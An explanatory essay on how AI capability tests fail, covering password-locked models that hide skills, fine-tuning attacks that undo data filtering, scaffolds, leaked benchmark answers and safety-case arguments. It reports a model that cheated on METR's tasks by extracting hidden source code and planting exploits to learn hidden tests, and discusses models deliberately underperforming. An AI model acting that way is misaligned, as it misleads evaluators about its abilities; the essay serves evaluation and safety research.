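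Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested the first half of this reasoning in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by deliberately hiding models' skills. They made models with about 7 billion weights imitate a much weaker model unless given a password, then tried to recover the hidden skills without it.

Recovering the hidden performance took very little training when good example answers were available. On tasks that call for a long answer, such as writing a program or solving a mathematics problem, a single example was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because one letter gives the model much less information than a worked solution. Training on one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each had its own password.

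Fine-tuning failed in several situations:

- **The examples were poor.** When the example answers came from a weaker model, the locked model overtook that model but often stopped well short of its own hidden level. More examples did not help.
- **The model could not imitate the examples well.** On the task of explaining what was wrong with a program, even good reference answers never brought the model up to its hidden level.
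- **There were no examples, and the model started too low.** Greenblatt and colleagues also had models write answers, kept the best ones and trained on those. This recovered most of the skill on some tasks. In mathematics, a model imitating a very weak one produced so few correct answers that there was little to train on.

Poor examples are also a practical concern. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 for dangerous skills used examples written by an earlier version of Claude. Their results suggest that the newer model could perform below its best in such a test.

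The models Greenblatt and colleagues used are now old and small, and the hidden skills were unusually easy to find because the researchers had trained each model to perform the task well. In a toy experiment with tiny models, a lock that hid a skill took two to four times as much data to undo if it was part of the original training than if it was added later. The researchers also say that their method does not measure what tools or scaffolds would add.

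In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Donoway, Joren and colleagues measured how much full fine-tuning raised a pre-trained model's score. They then tested how much of that gain they could recover by fine-tuning only a few randomly chosen weights. Changing 10 to 100 weights recovered up to half of the gain, and changing thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. In a model with 7 billion weights, 10,000 is about one in 700,000. The pattern held across tasks, model sizes and model families. But they compared their results with full fine-tuning, so they did not measure how far full fine-tuning itself falls short of the model's reachable capability.

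These results suggest that fine-tuning is a powerful way to search for a skill when the examples are good. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has the skill, and that fine-tuning would bring it out 95% of the time if the model has it. A failure then lowers the chance that the model has the skill to about 2%. If the search would succeed only half the time, a failure would lower it to about 18%.

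Failure after a long training run is stronger evidence that a model lacks a skill than failure after a short one, because the testers have tried to teach the skill as well as to find it. Success after a long run may mean that the training taught the model a new skill rather than revealed one it already had. *Bits That Count* measures this difference by how much information the training adds.

For some of the most worrying skills, good examples don't exist. Barnett and Thiergart note that nobody can train a model on examples of types of security flaw that no human has discovered yet. Testers who can recognise a correct answer can reward it instead, but only if the model sometimes produces one. Fine-tuning on correct answers may also expose a model that deliberately underperforms in tests, subject to the same conditions.

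### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A developer who controls pre-training can try to keep a model from ever learning certain facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with material related to biological threats removed. Their filter flagged documents that contained at least two words from a list of technical terms. One version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents used in the main stage of training. In another, a small language model checked some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

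O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with multiple-choice questions on relatively harmless biology that stands in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and in a second version they made the model judge each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores in other subjects did not drop noticeably.

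The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the missing kind of text, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this much better than models that had learned the material and then been trained to suppress it. Earlier suppression methods had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles undid the suppression, but it did not raise the filtered models' scores. This fits the idea that filtering keeps a model from acquiring knowledge that suppression would only hide.

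O'Brien and colleagues are cautious about how much protection this gives. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run thousands more. They think good training material would be harder to get than computing time. The organisers of the original biology test spent more than $200,000 on it and related material, and text on truly dangerous subjects might be harder to assemble. They also note that their attacks give only a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve, so, as with any failed search, a stronger attempt might still succeed.

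Other experiments have undone filtering more cheaply:

- *DETER* (2026) tested models with up to about 1 billion weights. In the largest, fine-tuning had to use about 20 times as much medical text to undo active suppression during pre-training as to undo simple filtering.
- *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that further training restored the lost performance. The computing cost was similar across model sizes, up to 3 billion weights.

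*DETER* measured how well a model predicts medical text. Some of that ability is vocabulary and style, which a model may relearn sooner than specific facts, so the result does not directly contradict O'Brien and colleagues. But it shows that a filter's durability depends on what testers count as recovery. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtered models improve more slowly on the missing subject as training compute grows, so larger models fall further behind where they would have been without filtering. The protein experiments suggest, however, that catching up may be no harder for a large model than for a small one.

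A much simpler way around a filter is to give the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the summary, since they could still read and use facts that their training had left out. The limit therefore applies only when the model has to answer without such a text.

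The protection that filtering training data offers depends on how hard the removed information is to find. If an attacker can find it with a search engine, filtering offers little protection, though O'Brien and colleagues observe that the model may then add little too, because the attacker could read the same page. If only a few experts know the information, or it appears only in secret documents, the limit could last much longer. Between these extremes are facts scattered over hundreds of papers, which an attacker might need the model's help to combine.

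### Mathematical limits

A proof about what a type of model can compute would set a different sort of upper limit, because no prompt could get around it while its assumptions held. Such proofs exist for transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers in sequence. Each layer can do many calculations at once, but the number of successive steps before the next token is the same however hard the problem is.

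Some problems seem to need more successive steps as they get larger. One is directed reachability, the problem of finding out whether a driver can get from one place to another on a map of one-way streets. Checking whether a single street leads from A to B is easy, but a route may consist of hundreds of streets, and the driver can't tell which ones matter without following them.

Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, use it to compare a transformer on its own with one in a scaffold. Their proof that the transformer on its own falls short has three steps:

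1. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve without growing too fast as the input gets longer.
2. Directed reachability is one of the hardest problems in another class, NL, which contains problems solvable with very little memory by a machine that can guess the right path. If a circuit in TC⁰ could solve reachability, TC⁰ would contain every problem in NL.
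3. Most experts believe that TC⁰ does not contain all of NL. If they are right, no such transformer gives the correct answer for every map.

The result survives if the model writes only a little reasoning before it answers. Suppose that for an input of length n it may write c log₂(n + 1) tokens, each chosen from k symbols. The number of different texts it could write is

k^(c log₂(n + 1)) = (n + 1)^(c log₂ k),

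which grows no faster than a fixed power of n. A circuit can check all these texts side by side with only two extra layers, so the problem stays in TC⁰. With longer reasoning there are too many possible texts for this argument, and the proof no longer applies. A model that wrote down each place it reached on a large map would be outside the theorem's assumptions.

A scaffold can also overcome the limit. It keeps a list of the places it has reached, queries the model about whether a street leads from one place to another, adds any new place to the list, and continues until it finds the destination or runs out of streets. On a map with N places, this takes at most N² queries, or 10,000 for a map with 100 places. The model only has to look up one street at a time, because the scaffold supplies the memory and repetition. With the scaffold, the same weights that could not solve the problem in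 one pass solve it for every map.

The theorem also doesn't apply to maps below a certain size, because its proof concerns inputs that grow without limit. A large enough transformer might answer correctly for every map with up to 50 places, so the theorem can't set an upper limit on one model's score on a benchmark of ordinary puzzles.

Gai and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments where they trained small models to simplify arithmetic expressions containing 20 operations. Models trained to write out only the first few steps did far worse on their own than in a scaffold that checked each step. Models trained to write 19 or all 20 steps did as well without the scaffold as with it.

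Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, solved 43.6% of competition mathematics problems in a scaffold that called it 85 times and combined its attempts. To test whether training could replace the scaffold, researchers trained the same model on records of successful scaffold runs and asked it to produce everything in one go. It levelled off near 36%. A tester who took that figure as the model's limit would have set the limit more than 7 points too low. Fine-tuning used as an upper-bound test can therefore miss what a model can do inside a scaffold, even when the training data comes from that scaffold.

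QED-Nano, a stronger mathematics model, showed no clear improvement with any of the scaffolds that used up to seven calls, but it did with a much larger one. A tester who tried a few small scaffolds and saw no gain might therefore stop too early.

### What would have to change

The table ranks the limits from hardest to easiest to overturn, assuming people are free to choose how they run the model.

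| Basis for the limit | What would have to change for it to fail |
|---|---|
| Training data that left out information which is hard to obtain | Someone gets the information and gives it to the model, or the model works it out |
| Failure after thorough fine-tuning on the task | Someone finds better examples, or adds a scaffold or tool that the testers did not use |
| A curve fitted across many models | A better training recipe appears, or the model in question was an exception all along |
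| A proof about models that write little or no reasoning | Someone lets the model write more, or calls it in a loop |

Filtering ranks first only when the information is scarce. Better prompts and scaffolds can't by themselves supply a secret measurement, so this limit doesn't weaken with every advance in AI the way most limits do. This ranking is provisional, because researchers have tested filtering mainly on small models, and a more capable model might reconstruct the missing facts from related knowledge. When a web search can find the information, filtering belongs at the bottom of the table.

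A limit based on fine-tuning is more exposed to progress in AI, because stronger models can write better examples and the scaffolds that the testers lacked. Someone still has to produce those examples or scaffolds, which may take time for a well-tested model. The fitted curve ranks lower because it was never a limit on a single model, and because the mathematics results show how far a limit can move within a few years.

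The proof is last in the table because existing practices are enough to overturn the practical limit. People already let models write long reasoning and run them in loops. If a system's design prevented both, the proof would move to the top, since only a surprising discovery in mathematics could then overturn the limit.

Testers also have to try combinations of methods. O'Brien and colleagues found that combining filtering with suppression gave better protection than either alone, and that suppression stopped models from using a text they were given. But when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and gave them the relevant text, every defence failed.

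## When the test or the wording is at fault

Claims of success can also be wrong. Companies have withdrawn them, and evaluators have lowered scores after finding mistakes in their own calculations. If corrections like these overturned demonstrations as often as new methods overturn claims of inability, neither kind of claim would last longer than the other. One success outweighs many failures only if the success is valid, and testers can misjudge that in several ways.

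### Withdrawn and corrected successes

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", hard questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Fortune, 2025). According to Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, the model had taken the answers from the internet, and Weil deleted the post. GPT-5 had shown a useful skill by finding solutions that the website had missed. But, as The Decoder noted, Weil's wording made it sound as if the model had produced the proofs itself.

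OpenAI corrected a smaller claim in February 2026. A group of mathematicians had set up First Proof, a test of ten results from their own unpublished papers, and given anyone, including AI companies, a week to prove them. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's chief scientist thought six of the company's ten proofs had a high chance of being correct. After reading the organisers' commentary and other experts' analysis, OpenAI concluded that its proof of problem 2 was wrong and lowered the number to at least five. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* also gives the number as five.

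Human help made the result harder to interpret. The rules barred mathematical input from people, but OpenAI's models had worked with "expert feedback" from mathematicians. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, OpenAI disclosed this and described the supervision as limited. Readers could therefore discount the result. Without the disclosure, they would have credited the model with ideas that may have come from a mathematician. Even a short remark can contribute a lot, since a model told that its third step is wrong no longer has to find the error.

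For the second round, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves, without knowing which system they were using, and had human referees judge the proofs, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. This made hidden help much harder, but people could still disagree about what counts as a proof. The referees accepted proofs with minor, easily repaired flaws, and Scientific American reported that some answers were so borderline that the final scores were partly a matter of chance. One of the organisers told Nature that several solutions to one problem copied phrases line by line from an earlier paper without citing it. Such a solution still shows that a model can adapt a known method to a new problem, but not that it can invent one.

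### Leaked answers

A model may pass a test because its training data contained the answers, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how this affected one of the most widely used programming benchmarks. The benchmark has 500 problems from real open-source projects. For each, the model receives the code and a description of a fault in it, and hidden tests check its repair.

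OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter, "edit_only", that the problem description did not specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter might have been added around version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software, and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. It could have learned about the parameter from the published release notes.

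To find out how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the official fix, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. OpenAI concluded that every leading model it tested had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training.

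If the answer has leaked, a model's success no longer shows that it can repair the fault, but the leak doesn't show that it can't. To find out whether it can, testers would need a similar problem that the model has never seen.

### Three scores for a model that cheated

A model can also cheat on a test. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold (METR, 2026).

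METR defines cheating as doing better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. It also put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. The result depends heavily on how METR counts such attempts.

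| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. This is the best of the three choices for recording what the model has demonstrated, because it gives no credit for stolen answers. However, it may underestimate what the model can do, since a model that copies an answer might have been able to work it out. Leaving out the cheating attempts treats them as uninformative, but it leaves METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the interval then corresponds to more than five years of full-time work.

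METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Instead, it used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

Cheating by extracting hidden source code is little evidence of whether a model can write the program itself, but it does show that the model can find and use weaknesses in a computer system. Someone assessing the risk of cyberattacks might learn more from those attempts than from the honest ones.

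### A mistake in METR's calculation

METR also had to correct its time horizons because of an error of its own. It estimates them by fitting a curve to a model's success rates on about 230 tasks:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))).

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β controls how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%.

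Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation of time horizons included a penalty on large values of β, the slope of the curve relating a model's success rate to task length. The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks, so its curve falls to 50% only among the longest ones, where METR has little data. A shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, which gives the model a longer time horizon. Removing the penalty cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models (METR, 2026).

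Other reasonable choices, such as which tasks to include, can matter more. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the full set of tasks and 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks METR had published. METR suspects that the drop is mainly due to how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. Leaked answers could also explain it, but Anthropic said it had not trained on the published tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them.

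In another check, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record but lowered its time horizon from 12 hours to 9. The original curve had to be shallow to fit the model's failures on a few easy tasks. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and fell to 50% success at a shorter task length.

Each recalculation changed the summary of Opus 4.6's results but not which tasks it had completed. A time horizon is an estimate, so it is likely to change more than a record of a model completing a particular task. METR (2026) had already warned in January that many people overstate how precise its time horizons are.

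### Why the best of many scores tends to be too high

The measured lower bound is the best valid score so far, which makes it sensitive to luck. A method's score on a limited number of tasks is its true success rate plus or minus some chance variation. When testers pick the highest of many scores, they tend to pick one that chance has pushed up. In symbols, if method i has a true success rate μᵢ and a measured score sᵢ that is right on average, then

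E[max(s₁, …, sₙ)] ≥ max(μ₁, …, μₙ),

where E stands for the average over many repetitions of the whole experiment.

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving each task with any of ten scaffolds, and testers try each scaffold on 50 tasks. A single score will typically be off by about 7 points either way, but the highest of the ten scores will average about 51%. There is a 64% chance that at least one scaffold will score 50% or more. With 50 scaffolds, the highest score would average about 56%.

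The measured lower bound can therefore exceed the reachable capability if testers treat a noisy score as exact. They can correct this by rerunning the top-scoring scaffold on new tasks, where it would average 40%. Larger tests also help. With 500 tasks for each scaffold, the best of ten would average about 43%.

Luck matters less when the claim is only that a model solved one particular problem, provided the model didn't guess from a short list of answers. A correct proof is still correct if the model found it on its thousandth attempt.

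METR's task lengths have a similar bias. They come from people's recorded times or from an expert's estimate, and about 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks that appear longest probably include many whose length METR has overestimated. METR thinks correcting for this could lower the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, but is very uncertain about the size of the effect. Long tasks are especially hard to time, and as of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

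### Correct solutions that fail the test

Faulty tests or problem descriptions can hide what a model can do. In a study of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% of the problems had test or description flaws serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible for even an excellent programmer to solve.

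In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a good solution did not need. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that never appeared in the description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. One description mentioned a single fault, but the tests also covered two others that the original programmers had fixed at the same time.

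OpenAI had chosen 138 problems that models often failed, so the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark is probably lower than the 59.4% found in that sample. Still, 82 problems were flawed, or 16% of the benchmark. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left 19% of the problems unsolved. Faulty tests could account for most of that remainder, but for less than the full 16 points, because models that had seen the answers solved some of the flawed problems.

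SWE-bench Verified thus hid models' ability on some problems and exaggerated it on others. The total score can't show which error was larger.

OpenAI advised developers to use a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with human checks found 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to be broken, while a group of software engineers found 34.1% to be broken. Some tests rejected correct solutions, and others let incomplete ones pass.

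Leading models had reached an 80.3% pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, then at least 7.7 of those points must come from broken tasks. Some of these passes may be good solutions by models that guessed an unstated requirement, but others may be incomplete repairs that the tests failed to catch. The broken tasks may also help explain why McFadyen and colleagues found that larger computing budgets barely raised scores on this benchmark, since extra tokens do not help a model when the test rejects a correct solution.

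### Bad evidence and new evidence

Weil's evidence was bad from the start, because GPT-5 had not proved ten open problems. The post he deleted is therefore not an example of a demonstration going out of date. The same is true of a programming score that depends on leaked answers.

Claims of inability can also rest on bad evidence, such as the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified. But they can lose their support even when the tests were sound and the records accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol's 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games was correct for the scaffold OpenAI used first, but it stopped being a good guide to the model's abilities once OpenAI changed two settings.

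| Later discovery | Effect on a demonstration | Effect on an inability claim |
|---|---|---|
| The model had seen the answers or cheated | It loses its support | It can stand again if this was the only success against it |
| The test rejected correct solutions | None | It loses some or all of its support |
| A different method reaches the threshold | None | It is false |
| A different method falls short | None | It gains some support |

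This answers the objection in principle, but someone reading about a new success doesn't yet know whether the evidence is good. False successes are a particular problem when few models have the capability. Suppose that 2 of 100 models can do a difficult task and that tests identify both. If leaks, cheating or bad scoring make 5% of the other 98 appear to succeed, there will be about five false successes and two real ones, so only 29% of the reported successes are genuine. A second check that catches nine out of ten false successes, without rejecting any real ones, raises that share to 80%.

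One success should therefore outweigh many failures only if someone has checked it. Checking a success is often easier than searching for a capability, because the checker has a particular run to examine. Someone who doubts a reported failure has to think of untried methods.

When many experts examine a striking claim, they may also discover bad evidence fairly soon. Bloom answered Weil's post within days. But flaws in a benchmark can go unnoticed for much longer, and OpenAI published its study of SWE-bench Verified 18 months after releasing the benchmark. A success that has survived years of close examination is less likely to have a hidden flaw. Years without a new success are weaker support for an inability claim if better methods keep appearing.

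### True results that stop being useful

A demonstration can stay true but lose its practical value. When The Decoder reported METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the US government was blocking Anthropic's Mythos 5. Any earlier test results for Mythos 5 were still evidence of its abilities, but a company that wanted to use the model could not act on them.

A hospital may choose a product because it reads scans well, and the provider may later change the model inside it. The old score would still be correct for the old model, but the claim "our system can read these scans" might now be false. For buyers, a demonstrated capability can go out of date as quickly as a reported failure, so they need to test the product again after each change.

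Some results apply to a version that customers never receive. OpenAI gave METR access to the final GPT-5.6 Sol and to a version METR calls "railfree".

An old success stays more useful to someone assessing danger. Withdrawing a model from the public does not delete its weights, so a thief or an employee with a copy could still use it. If every copy is gone, relying on the old result only makes the assessor more cautious than necessary.

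### "This model cannot" and "AI cannot"

Many published failures concern one model, but the conclusions drawn from them are about AI in general. If s(a, m) is the score of model a with method m, and T is again the threshold, the two claims are:

- This model cannot: s(a, m) < T for every available method m.
- AI cannot: s(a, m) < T for every available model a and every available method m.

A claim that "AI" cannot do something covers every model, including those nobody tested. Suppose researchers find that GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, fails at diagnosing patients, and a newer model then succeeds at the same test. The claim "AI cannot diagnose these patients" is now false, but the claim that GPT-4o mini cannot diagnose them has as much support as before, because the newer model has different weights. Only a success by GPT-4o mini itself would refute that claim. The newer model's success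 is no reason to think the researchers tested the older one badly.

Developers release new models often, and a better one can also make a statement about AI in general false. Such a statement may even be false on the day it appears, if a better model was already available when the researchers ran their test.

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched a database of academic papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 18,574 that evaluated named language models in fields such as medicine, law, programming and education. To measure how far behind the tested models were, they compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available when its researchers ran their tests.

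The comparison used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on this scale, and GPT-5 scores 150. The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. The leading models gained about 12.5 points a year over the period, so this gap equals about ten months of progress. The gap widened by about 4 points a year. In early 2026, papers still tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, more often than any other model.

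About 52.5% of the abstracts stated conclusions about AI or language models in general instead of the models tested (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%). That figure includes both favourable and unfavourable conclusions, so it is not the share of papers claiming that AI cannot do something. A favourable claim can also be too broad. "AI can diagnose these patients" is true if one system can, but a doctor who reads it may have access only to a weaker one.

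The researchers also reported little about how they had used the models. Among papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, only 2.2% of abstracts stated whether it was on, compared with 21.2% of the full texts Gringras and Salahshoor could examine. Readers often can't tell whether a low score came from the model or from a setting the researchers had left off.

The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. Most papers do not give test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. When they assumed a full year instead, the median gap fell to 3.83 points. For the 746 papers with a stated test date and a usable score, it was 3.52 points, or between three and four months of progress. These papers may differ from the others, but their lower median suggests that the main figure could be too high.

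With no assumed delay, the median was 14.84 points, which is close to the gap between the tested model and the best one available on publication day. This figure is probably a better guide to current AI for someone reading a new paper, even if the researchers used a good model when they began.

Gringras and Salahshoor used a single language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to select and classify the papers, and for most of them it read only the title and abstract. Two people checked a sample. The share of abstracts with general conclusions is 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on which person's judgments are taken as correct. The search also found only about 60% of the relevant papers in the two subject areas where they checked its coverage. The papers it missed did not appear to use more advanced models.

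The index can also favour models that people have tested in more ways, because it takes each model's best score on a benchmark across different settings. A specialised model may score low on a general index even if it is very good in its own field.

Even a large gap does not show that a paper's conclusion is wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the experiments with newer models, and the best model may also have failed some of the tasks. They also did not find that papers with negative conclusions used models further behind the best than papers with positive ones did. The estimated difference was −0.29 points, with a 95% interval from −0.79 to 0.20. The results therefore do not support the idea that researchers reach negative conclusions mainly because they test older models.

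More careful wording would remove much of the problem. Gringras and Salahshoor propose that every paper state the exact model version, whether the conclusions concern the best available AI or only that kind of model, and whether reasoning was on. They estimate that this would take about two sentences.

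## Which parts of a safety case weaken with time

A developer who cites a model's failure on capability tests as a reason to release it without extra safeguards assumes that the testers chose suitable tasks, elicited its capabilities well and got at least as much out of it as later users will. Assumptions about what happened during testing stay true, but those about future changes or other people's abilities can become false even if the developer changes nothing.

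### The premises of an inability argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) compares a dangerous AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. An inability argument is like saying that the robber is an infant who can't yet walk, while a control argument, which relies on restrictions, is like saying that the robber is in jail. A fixed model doesn't grow up as an infant does, but someone could still help it do what it can't do alone.

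Several of the inability argument's six premises concern a red team (people who act as attackers) and its proxy tasks (safe exercises that stand in for dangerous ones).

| Premise | What could make it fail later |
|---|---|
| The red team has identified the strategies by which users, or the system itself, could cause the harm | Someone thinks of a new strategy |
| A system that fails the proxy tasks can't carry out those strategies | Someone finds a way round the step that a proxy task stands for |
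| The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning | Nothing, if the tests were valid |
| Fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability to do the proxy tasks | Better examples or training methods get more out of the system |
| The system will keep failing as it learns or as people modify it during deployment | New training, new data or new tools |
| The red team is good enough at finding harmful strategies, compared with users and the system | Users gain skills, money or methods that the red team lacked |

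The record of failure after fine-tuning lasts as long as any other test result, but it can't support a claim about next year without the other premises. One of Clymer and colleagues' proxy tasks is opening an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, because a model might have to earn money to survive on the internet. A model that failed this test could still earn money if a person opened the account and handed it over, so the old result would be accurate but would no longer rule out the strategy.

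The premise that fine-tuning is reliable can also be false from the start, for example because the model could succeed by a strategy other than the one in its training examples. The developer would not discover this by watching for new methods.

A system that keeps learning can also change during deployment. Clymer and colleagues imagine one that trains on hundreds of conversations with biology professors and infers weapon-making steps it didn't know when the red team tested it. Fixing the model's weights prevents this, but people can still build new scaffolds around the model. Their paper therefore ties each safety case to a "deployment window", a stated period that regulators can extend only by reassessing the system.

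Clymer and colleagues accept that a red team will probably not find the best scaffold for a task. A developer can argue that scaffolds won't improve enough during the window to make the model dangerous. Otherwise, it can watch for improvements and withdraw the model if necessary, but withdrawal works only if nobody else has the weights.

The argument needs all six premises, so small losses of confidence add up. If each premise has a 95% chance of being true, and the chances are independent, all six hold with probability 0.95⁶, or about 74%. If a year of new methods lowers the chance for two of them to 80%, the total falls to about 52%. A model may be harmless even if a premise is false, so the other 48% is not the chance of disaster. The chances are also unlikely to be independent, since one new scaffold could both let the model pass the proxy tasks and let ordinary users draw more out of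 it than the old red team did.

Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as potentially strong for models that are far from dangerous, such as GPT-2, an early language model. They expect these arguments to stop working as AI improves. A system that could automate half of the cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some dangerous skills, so retesting it would not restore the argument.

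### From a broad objective to a test score

A developer has to turn these general premises into claims that someone can check. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how this might work for cyberattacks. They arrange the case as a tree, with a broad claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom:

1. The objective is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
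2. Risk models describe how the harm could happen. Each combines an attacker, a type of attack and a target. In the worked example, the model must not raise a technical person without security expertise to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" in attacks on critical national infrastructure.
3. Proxy tasks stand for the skills in each risk model. The example uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player proves success by finding a hidden string of characters. The developer sets a threshold from the scores of people at different levels of skill.
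4. The evaluation measures performance on the proxy tasks. Testers may run the model on its own, give it some human help, or compare people who use it with people who don't. The developer has to show both that the score is below the threshold and that the testers elicited the model adequately.

New attacks threaten the upper part of the tree. The developer tests at least the easiest risk models, assuming that an AI model too weak for a simple attack will also be too weak for a difficult one. A later tool could make the difficult attack the easier of the two by automating its hardest steps. A low score on the simple attack would then be little evidence that the model can't carry out the difficult one.

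For attacks unlike any known ones, Goemans and colleagues rely on what the developer does after release and don't claim that tests can show the model is incapable. They ask the developer to monitor how people use the model and what attackers are doing, and to have procedures for revising the safety case and for taking the model offline quickly. The paper gives two defeaters, which are reasons the claim might fail despite its evidence: harm could happen faster than the developer can respond, and the developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product.

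A safety case can also get stronger with time. The thresholds depend on what people can do without the model, for example with only an internet search. If free tools make novices better at these tasks, the model adds less to what they can already do. The developer would have to measure the new human scores before relying on this. Goemans and colleagues think such experiments are already hard to make realistic, because volunteers don't have the motives or constraints of real attackers.

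The developer must also claim at several levels that its list is complete. The template leaves some of these claims as assumptions without evidence, such as the claim that the testers have considered every important reason a model might score below its ability.

Staff of the AI Security Institute helped write the template. In *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, the institute calls inability a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities, but says confidence in it should fall as scores approach the thresholds. A small error in choosing tasks or eliciting capabilities matters little when the score is far below the threshold, but may change the conclusion when the score is close to it.

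### The claim that testers tried hard enough

The template's claim that elicitation was adequate is the one new methods are most likely to undermine. Goemans and colleagues let the standard depend on the attacker. Limited effort may be enough when the risk model concerns novices, but a risk model about a well-resourced state requires the best elicitation known. To meet that higher standard, testers rewrite prompts, add tools and scaffolds, and fine-tune the model, repeating this until the gains shrink and no obviously avoidable failures remain. Ideally, they stop only when they know of no other approach that would predictably improve results much.

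That last condition depends on what the testers know at the time. Once someone publishes a better approach, the same effort no longer meets the standard. The template suggests three kinds of evidence, each with a different weakness.

Testers can give independent reviewers their report and the transcripts of individual runs, and can cite published guidelines and audits of their procedures. These documents remain useful over time, and a reviewer can later use them to check whether the testers tried a particular new method. But they don't prove that the tests brought out the model's full capability, since even a thoroughly documented test can use a poor scaffold.

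Testers can also monitor public leaderboards, software sites and new papers for improvements to similar models. This is the only one of the three kinds of evidence that the developer keeps renewing after the first test. The corresponding defeater is that some people have reasons to keep their improvements secret. For example, a criminal group with a better scaffold is unlikely to submit it to a public leaderboard.

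Leaderboards can mislead even when nobody is hiding anything. The official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard did not show what GPT-5.6 Sol could do with two settings changed. A score can also rise without a gain in capability. On SWE-bench, one of the leaderboards that Goemans and colleagues recommend, models had seen some of the answers.

Fine-tuning is the remaining kind of evidence, and its defeater is that an attacker may have better examples than the testers did. Goemans and colleagues suggest that a state might have a secret database of security flaws, and a model that learned little from the testers' data might learn much more from that database. An attacker may also obtain better data after the test.

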